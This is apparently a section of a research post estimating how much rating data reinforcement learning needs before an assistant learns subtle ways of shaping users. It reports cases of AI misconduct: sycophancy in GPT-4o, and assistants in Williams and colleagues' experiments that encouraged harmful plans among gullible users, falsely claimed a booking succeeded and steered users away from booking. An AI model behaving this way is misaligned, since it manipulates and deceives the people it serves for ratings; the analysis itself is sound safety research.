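Selection is a crude way to learn, since each round only picks one version from a few, but its effects can add up. Suppose versions vary in how much they shape users, and this has a correlation of 0.3 with measured retention. If both are normally distributed, the version with the highest retention out of five will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in user-shaping. Over ten rounds, the shift would be about 3.5 standard deviations if the new versions vary around each winner as widely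 as the first ones did. However, selection can't produce an elaborate scheme that no version contains, and it has no effect if the versions behave alike.

This weakens the protection that comes from judging each turn separately. A developer might train every version with own-turn credit, so that no message is rewarded for its later effects, but then release the version with the best retention. Choosing a version that way reintroduces the multi-turn incentive.

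A reward model can serve the same purpose before any user sees the new version. Han and colleagues calculated the average predicted Love rate of ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot on 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in A/B tests, and they recommend using the score, along with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. They also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. None of the ten versions had been trained on the Love score, so the correlation may be weaker for versions that have been.

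In the GPT-4o tests, users returned to HH more often, but the versions differed in several ways, so the tests don't show that flattery was the reason. The tests also predicted the public reaction poorly, as many users complained about the flattery within days of release. OpenAI restored the March version, but that was also too sycophantic, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Developers can also select against influence if they measure it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process before the April update. It has since added one and said it would block releases over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It later retired GPT-4o, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Flattery is fairly easy to test for because it is visible in a single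 reply. Testing for the remark about relatives would require tracking the user to the end of the conversation, and perhaps until the rejection letter arrives.

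## How many conversations a subtle influence takes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and local optima as reasons why an AI system may never act on an incentive to influence people. The two-choice example roughly shows how little data counts as "limited".

### The estimate

Suppose a habit raises the chance of a thumbs-up by $\delta$, and the assistant shows the habit with probability $p$ when it has the opportunity. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward that remains after subtracting a baseline. Along the direction that strengthens the habit, signal and noise are equal in a batch of about

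$$N \approx \frac{T\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

conversations. Each of the $T$ turns adds $\sigma^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance, and the squared signal is $\delta^2p^2(1-p)^2$. With ten turns, $\sigma^2 = \tfrac14$, $p = \tfrac12$ and $\delta = 0.02$, $N$ is the 25,000 found earlier. If the other turns overlap only partly with the one that matters, $1 + \rho(T-1)$ replaces $T$.

$N$ depends most on the size of the effect, which is the hardest input to know. An effect of 0.002, or one extra thumbs-up in 500 conversations, takes 2.5 million conversations.

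The assistant also learns a habit slowly if it rarely tries it. $N$ rises about 25-fold if the assistant makes the remark about relatives at only one opportunity in a hundred. This effect weakens as the habit becomes more common, so learning that starts very slowly can speed up later.

Most users don't leave ratings. If one in a hundred does, and the assistant's message doesn't affect who rates, $N$ rises 100-fold, whether the developer discards the unrated conversations or counts them as neutral. Counting them as neutral divides both the average gradient and the variance by 100, so the noise scale, which is the variance divided by the square of the average gradient, rises 100-fold.

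### Influence that works on a few people

Suppose the habit works on only a share $q$ of users. If the assistant can recognise them from the transcript, it can learn to use the habit with them alone. Only their conversations then contribute signal or noise along that direction, so $N$ rises by a factor of $1/q$. The same factor applies when only a share $q$ of conversations offer a chance to use the habit. If one conversation in fifty mentions someone who could check the assistant's advice, learning how to respond takes 50 times as many conversations as it would if they all did.

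If the assistant can't recognise susceptible users, it learns from the average effect across all users, which is $q\delta$. Conversations with everyone else also add noise, so $N$ rises by a factor of $1/q^2$. If 2% of users are susceptible, that factor is 2,500, compared with 50 if the assistant can recognise them.

The $1/q^2$ case also assumes that the habit has no effect on the other 98% of users. A gain of 0.02 among 2% of users adds only 0.0004 to the average. If the habit lowers everyone else's chance of giving a thumbs-up by slightly more than that, its average effect is negative and training suppresses it, however many conversations the developer collects.

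The table combines these factors for ten turns and $\sigma^2 = \tfrac14$, with $\delta = 0.02$ and $p = \tfrac12$ unless the row gives another value. The last column shows how many conversations would be enough if an estimator could isolate the turn that matters.

| Case | REINFORCE | Without the factor $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Effect of 0.02 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Effect of 0.002 | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
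| Assistant tries the habit 1% of the time | 630,000 | 63,000 |
| 1% of users leave a rating | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
| 2% of users susceptible, recognisable | 1.25 million | 125,000 |
| 2% of users susceptible, not recognisable | 62.5 million | 6.25 million |
| Habit tried 1% of the time, 1% leave a rating | 63 million | 6.3 million |
| The same, and 2% susceptible, recognisable | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
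| The same, and 2% susceptible, not recognisable | 160 billion | 16 billion |

The number of conversations needed to learn a subtle influence varies widely. A weak influence takes few if it works on everyone and the assistant already uses it half the time. An influence may take too many conversations to be learned in practice if the assistant seldom tries it, it works only on a few people the assistant can't identify, and few users ever give a rating.

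### Small updates add up

$N$ is a batch size, not the total number of conversations that training needs, and learning doesn't stop below it. Suppose training uses $M$ conversations spread over many small updates, and the policy changes little in the meantime. The systematic change in the habit grows with $M$ and the random change with $\sqrt{M}$, so their ratio is

$$\sqrt{M/N}.$$

The ratio of systematic to random change does not depend on the batch size. With $N = 25{,}000$, 250 batches of 100 conversations give the same ratio as one batch of 25,000. After 100,000 conversations the systematic change is twice as large as the random change, and after 2.5 million it is ten times as large.

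How far the habit has spread by then depends on the learning rate. With a very low rate, the policy may have hardly changed. With a high rate, chance may establish the habit, or nearly eliminate it, well before the signal dominates.

Many faint habits can also add up to a clear change. Suppose there are 100 independent ways of shaping users, each with an $N$ of 25,000, and training uses 2,500 conversations. For each habit, the signal is about a third of the noise, which gives it a 62% chance of moving in the direction that raises ratings. But on average 62 of the 100 habits move that way, and the average shift across all 100 is more than three times its standard error. The assistant has become more manipulative overall, although the habits responsible can't be identified from the ratings.

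### The part that no estimator removes

Without the factor $T$, the estimate is $\sigma^2/(p(1-p)\delta^2)$. This is also the answer to a question about sampling. If an analyst compares the average rating of $M$ conversations with and without the habit, the difference has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Mp} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M(1-p)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M\,p(1-p)}.$$

The estimate's standard error equals $\delta$ at that number of conversations, which is $1/\delta^2$, or 2,500, when $p = \tfrac12$ and $\sigma^2 = \tfrac14$.

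It may seem unfair to credit an estimator with removing all of the factor $T$, because the analyst knew in advance that the first turn mattered. A learner without that knowledge could fit a separate effect for every turn from the same conversations. Most of these effects would be pure noise, and the largest of $T$ such estimates is typically around $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ standard errors. The real effect reaches that size after about

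$$\frac{2\ln T}{\delta^2}$$

conversations. This is 11,500 for ten turns, 20,000 for fifty and 35,000 for a thousand. For REINFORCE, $N$ at a thousand turns is 2.5 million, and that only makes the signal equal to the noise.

Learning theorists call a bound horizon-free if it grows at most logarithmically with the length of the task while the total reward stays within fixed limits. Such bounds usually still depend on how many different situations the learner must tell apart. The two-choice example has one situation per turn, but a real conversation could go in a practically unlimited number of directions. So a horizon-free bound shows that length alone isn't what makes learning hard, but it doesn't mean that real conversations are easy to learn from.

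The relevant length may also change during training. Hilton and colleagues speculate that it depends partly on the delay between the actions the agent is currently learning and their rewards, and that this delay may grow as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. An assistant would then learn flattery first, and influence that takes eight turns to produce a benefit would start to matter once the quick gains had run out.

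### How much information a rating carries

Another reason to expect slow learning is that a pass-or-fail reward provides little information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about three bits of information for most of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and reaches that maximum only when success is 50% likely. An attempt that takes 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one that takes a million tokens at most a millionth of a bit.

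*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same reasoning. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one run, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gave it at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per attempt. The smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. In the company's experiments, even add-ons this small learned as well from reinforcement learning as the full model did. A lack of storage is therefore unlikely to stop an assistant from learning a new habit.

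A thumbs-up carries one bit if half of all conversations earn one, 0.47 bits if 90% do and 0.08 bits if 99% do. Almost all of this information is about the user's mood and other things unrelated to the habit. In the two-choice example, what one rating reveals about whether A or B is better is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.0003 \text{ bits},$$

so it takes about 3,500 conversations to collect one bit on that question. The limit of one bit per conversation is thus far too generous for a subtle influence, and the tighter limit is $1/\delta^2$ again, apart from a constant.

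The number of bits needed can be small too. Making a habit nearly certain takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is its initial probability. That is 6.6 bits for something the assistant does one time in a hundred and 20 for one time in a million. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that reinforcement learning works because its few bits all concern the objective, while most of the information in pre-training concerns irrelevant details of the text. It notes that strong gains often appear within ten training steps. On this account, reinforcement learning can move a model only a short distance from what it already does, but very precisely.

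The post treats the single bit from each attempt as free of noise, although a footnote says the signal may have high variance. This assumption fits a mathematics answer marked by a program much better than it fits a user's rating. But the post's point about distance also applies to user-shaping. People have written a great deal about discouraging a friend from seeking a second opinion, so a pre-trained model can already do it, and training only has to make it more frequent. A scheme that the model would have to invent is much further from what it can already do.

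Ord warns that his figures are upper limits, and that a bit of information about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web page. His best guess is that scarce information limits the breadth of what reinforcement learning teaches more than its depth. This suggests that an assistant would learn one general habit for shaping users, such as sounding certain, much sooner than separate techniques for many types of user.

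### Influence that builds up slowly

Some influence is hard to detect because each message changes the user only slightly. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in recommender systems, where a policy can affect users' satisfaction over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The paper cites earlier evidence that changes in ad quality alter people's willingness to click over months.

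Their model has two kinds of recommendation. "Chocolate" gets more engagement straight away but slowly lowers satisfaction, while "kale" does the reverse. A user's satisfaction is hidden and changes a little after each item. Kale is better when satisfaction is low and chocolate is better above a certain level, but the long-run difference between them is small at every level. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction level and repeated the learning ten times, the estimated values of the two were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels, and the resulting policies were very poor.

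Unlike the noise that $N$ measures, this error arises because the system has to infer a hidden state from an imperfect summary of the user's history. Mladenov and colleagues call it irresolvable because collecting more data with the same summary doesn't remove it. An assistant that reads the whole transcript has a better summary, but it still can't see what the user has decided not to say.

Their remedy is to hold each action fixed for several steps. The value of the best action stays the same if the system would have repeated it anyway, while the loss from a worse action accumulates over the repetitions, so the gap between their values grows. This works when users change slowly, because the best action seldom changes during the repetitions. A penalty for switching actions has a similar effect and is more flexible.

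In the two-choice example, suppose each A in a conversation of $T = 10$ turns raises the chance of a thumbs-up by $\delta = 0.002$. If the assistant chooses afresh in every turn, the noise scale is $1/(T\delta^2)$, or 25,000 conversations. If it chooses once and keeps to that choice, the single decision has an effect of $T\delta = 0.02$, and the noise scale falls to $1/(T^2\delta^2)$, or 2,500 conversations.

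*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) cites this technique as a reason to think that the long-horizon problem seems addressable, so the slow pace at which users change won't protect them from a recommender for long. A language model may not need the technique, because its later messages tend to continue the tone of its earlier ones. A discouraging tone in turn 1 may therefore persist for the whole conversation and act much like a repeated choice.

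### How a KL penalty caps learning

Even unlimited data doesn't guarantee that an assistant adopts a habit, because developers often penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty is

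$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected final reward after message $a$. If A's expected reward is $\delta$ higher than B's, the log-odds of A rise by exactly $\delta/\beta$ and then stop rising:

| Effect on rating | $\beta$ | Shift in log-odds | Habit starting at 50% | Habit starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 88% | 7% |
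| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The cap is even lower if one parameter controls the choice in every turn. Raising the probability of A in turn 1 then raises it in the other turns, where this adds no reward but still adds to the penalty. The shift is $\delta/(T\beta)$, which is 0.2 instead of 2 for ten turns with $\delta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

Unlike noise, this cap doesn't weaken as conversations accumulate. However, it limits useful habits with small effects just as much, and it does little against flattery with a large effect. The cap also depends on the reference staying fixed. If the developer makes each new version the reference for the next, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ allow the same total shift as one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

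Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, compared how much such penalties and the reward contribute to the gradient. They sorted prompts into six groups by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt. The reward's part of the gradient grew with this variation, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same size in every group. When nearly every attempt at a prompt earned the same reward, the updates therefore came almost entirely from the penalty and the bonus.

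The models then drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the question, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse. To counter it, they train only on the prompts whose rewards have the highest variance, and they report that this improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

With users' ratings, the variance of the reward is a poor guide to what the assistant can learn. In the two-choice example, the rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the assistant's choice alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.01. Selecting for high variance would mainly select users whose ratings are erratic. Wang and colleagues' analysis separates useful reward differences from random ones, but the variance they use for filtering includes both.

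A reward model removes the random part, but the gradient is still weak relative to the full penalty, so the cap of $\delta/\beta$ still applies. GRPO can remove this cap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an exact reward model scores conversations at 0.51 after A and 0.49 after B, and nothing else affects the scores, normalisation turns them into $+1$ and $-1$. This increases the difference from 0.02 to 2 and, at $\beta = 0.1$, the allowed shift at the start of training from 0.2 to 20. If nine other choices each change the predicted rating by 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the allowed shift is about 1.3, enough to raise a habit from 50% to 79%. A developer who combines a precise reward model with normalised rewards may therefore be relying on a cap that no longer applies.

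### A check against simulated users

The experiments by Williams and colleagues come closest to testing the estimate, since their assistants learned to manipulate users for better ratings. The researchers generated about 128,000 starting situations in four environments, with conversations of one or two turns. In each training iteration, they sampled 160 starting situations per environment and ran one conversation from each. They then treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

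The two-turn setting in which a user asks whether to try something harmful has eight versions, covering topics such as smoking and gambling. The paper doesn't specify whether it used 160 conversations per iteration for each version or for the whole setting, so an iteration had either 1,280 conversations or 160. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations, probably after several hundred to several thousand conversations, and became more extreme as training continued. Before training, the model was almost entirely harmless in most of the settings.

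This is far fewer than 25,000, but the simulated users made learning much easier. Another language model played the user and gave a probability for each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average. Using this average removes the noise of a user who rates the same message differently on different days. The effects were also large, because the researchers told the simulated user what to like.

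For example, suppose a conversation has one turn, the harmful reply raises the rating by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant tries it 1% of the time, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.2. These invented values give an $N$ of only about 45 conversations, or 90 for two turns. The estimate predicts fast learning for effects of this size, so we can't infer from the experiment how quickly an assistant learns an effect of 0.02 from real ratings.

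The training method may also have sped up the discovery of rare behaviour. A reply that the assistant tries 1% of the time turns up about 1.6 times in 160 conversations. If those conversations get the highest ratings, they make up about 16% of the ten thumbs-up examples. Williams and colleagues suggest that their method was also good at detecting slight changes to harmless answers that raised the reward. Training can therefore produce behaviour that the original model would never have shown, as long as each step towards it is common enough to learn from.

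In a therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of "gameable" users, who give high ratings to harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. With the invented values above, the factor $1/q$ raises $N$ from 45 to about 2,200 conversations, which is still feasible in training.

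This result depended on the assistant recognising gameable users, whom the starting text described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant could also learn the harmful behaviour from an arbitrary clue. When the two types of user differed only in whether they liked red or blue, it learned faster than when the text called users gullible. When the openings were identical, it could tell the types apart only from what users said during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

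These extra tests used equal numbers of both types. At $q = \tfrac12$, the factors $1/q$ and $1/q^2$ are only 2 and 4, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an assistant could learn to exploit a 2% minority that it can't recognise. It probably couldn't in the therapy setting, because the other 98% wanted the assistant to talk them out of the harmful plan, so encouraging everyone would have lowered the average rating.

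The experiments also show that an influence can be hard to spot and still have a large effect on the rating. In the booking setting, a tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination, which a reader might see as ordinary advice. $N$ depends on $\delta$, the effect on the rating, and not on how suspicious a message looks, so the remark about relatives could also take few conversations to learn.

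An assistant may not need to learn each habit separately. Williams and colleagues trained a model only to give advice on harmful actions, and it also lied consistently about bookings when they tested it in that setting. When habits transfer this way, the estimate does not apply to the second habit, because the conversations that taught the first also taught the second.

### Why the ten-step result does not settle the matter

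With the invented values above, ten turns raise $N$ from 45 conversations to about 450, which a few iterations could still supply. If those values are roughly right, something other than gradient noise must have kept training from producing extra harm in the ten-step runs by Williams and colleagues.

One possible explanation is the method, an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples labelled good or bad and doesn't compute the REINFORCE estimate. It gave every message in a selected conversation the same label, which spread credit over all turns. But its reward was the average of the ratings for each turn, not one rating at the end, so an early message that pleased the user raised the conversation's reward whatever happened later.

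There may also have been little room for the rate of harmful behaviour to rise. It was already high in the short conversations because the simulated users rewarded such behaviour so strongly. A longer conversation would raise the rate only if it allowed something that two turns did not.

To isolate the effect of variance, an experiment would have to keep the size of the influence fixed, give a single noisy rating after the last turn, and vary only the number of irrelevant turns in between. It would also have to measure the gradient's variance directly. The ten-step runs were only exploratory, and noise could explain their instability, but so could several other problems.

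### Training runs and product traffic

Published training runs are large enough for some of the cases in the table. Thinking Machines' mathematics run had about 320,000 attempts. The run that used reinforcement learning to teach DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason had 5.3 million, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 attempts per question. Programs can mark such tasks, so these runs show only how many attempts a developer can generate.

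A run of 5.3 million ten-turn conversations, each rated once, would be large enough for the cases with an effect of 0.02 and a habit that the assistant tries 1% of the time. It would also be large enough if 2% of users were susceptible and the assistant could recognise them, but not if it couldn't. The margin is smaller when only some conversations offer an opportunity for the influence. If one conversation in a hundred offers a chance to discourage outside advice, the run contains 53,000 such chances. The signal would be about 1.5 times the noise if the assistant took half of them, but only 0.3 times if it took 1%.

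In practice, simulated users or a reward model would supply the ratings, and either could rate more than 1% of conversations. With a reward model, the estimate applies to the ratings the developer used to fit the model, rather than to the attempts in the run.

A popular product with ten million conversations a day would collect 25,000 in four minutes. It would take six days to collect the 63 million needed when the assistant tries the habit 1% of the time and 1% of users leave a rating. If also only 2% of users are susceptible, it would take ten months if the assistant can recognise them and 43 years if it can't. An estimator that removes the factor $T$ would reduce the 43 years to about four.

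But not all traffic becomes training data. Users may not have agreed to let the developer train on their conversations, and the developer may use only a small sample of those it is allowed to use. Old conversations also come from old policies, and correcting for that becomes very noisy in long conversations. A single update therefore uses the traffic between two releases, which for Cursor's Composer can be about five hours apart. At ten million conversations a day, five hours provide about two million. If the assistant uses the habit half the time and 1% of users leave a rating, it takes 2.5 million conversations for the signal to match the noise, so the signal in one update would be a little weaker than the noise. After a week of such updates, it would be about five times as strong as the noise.
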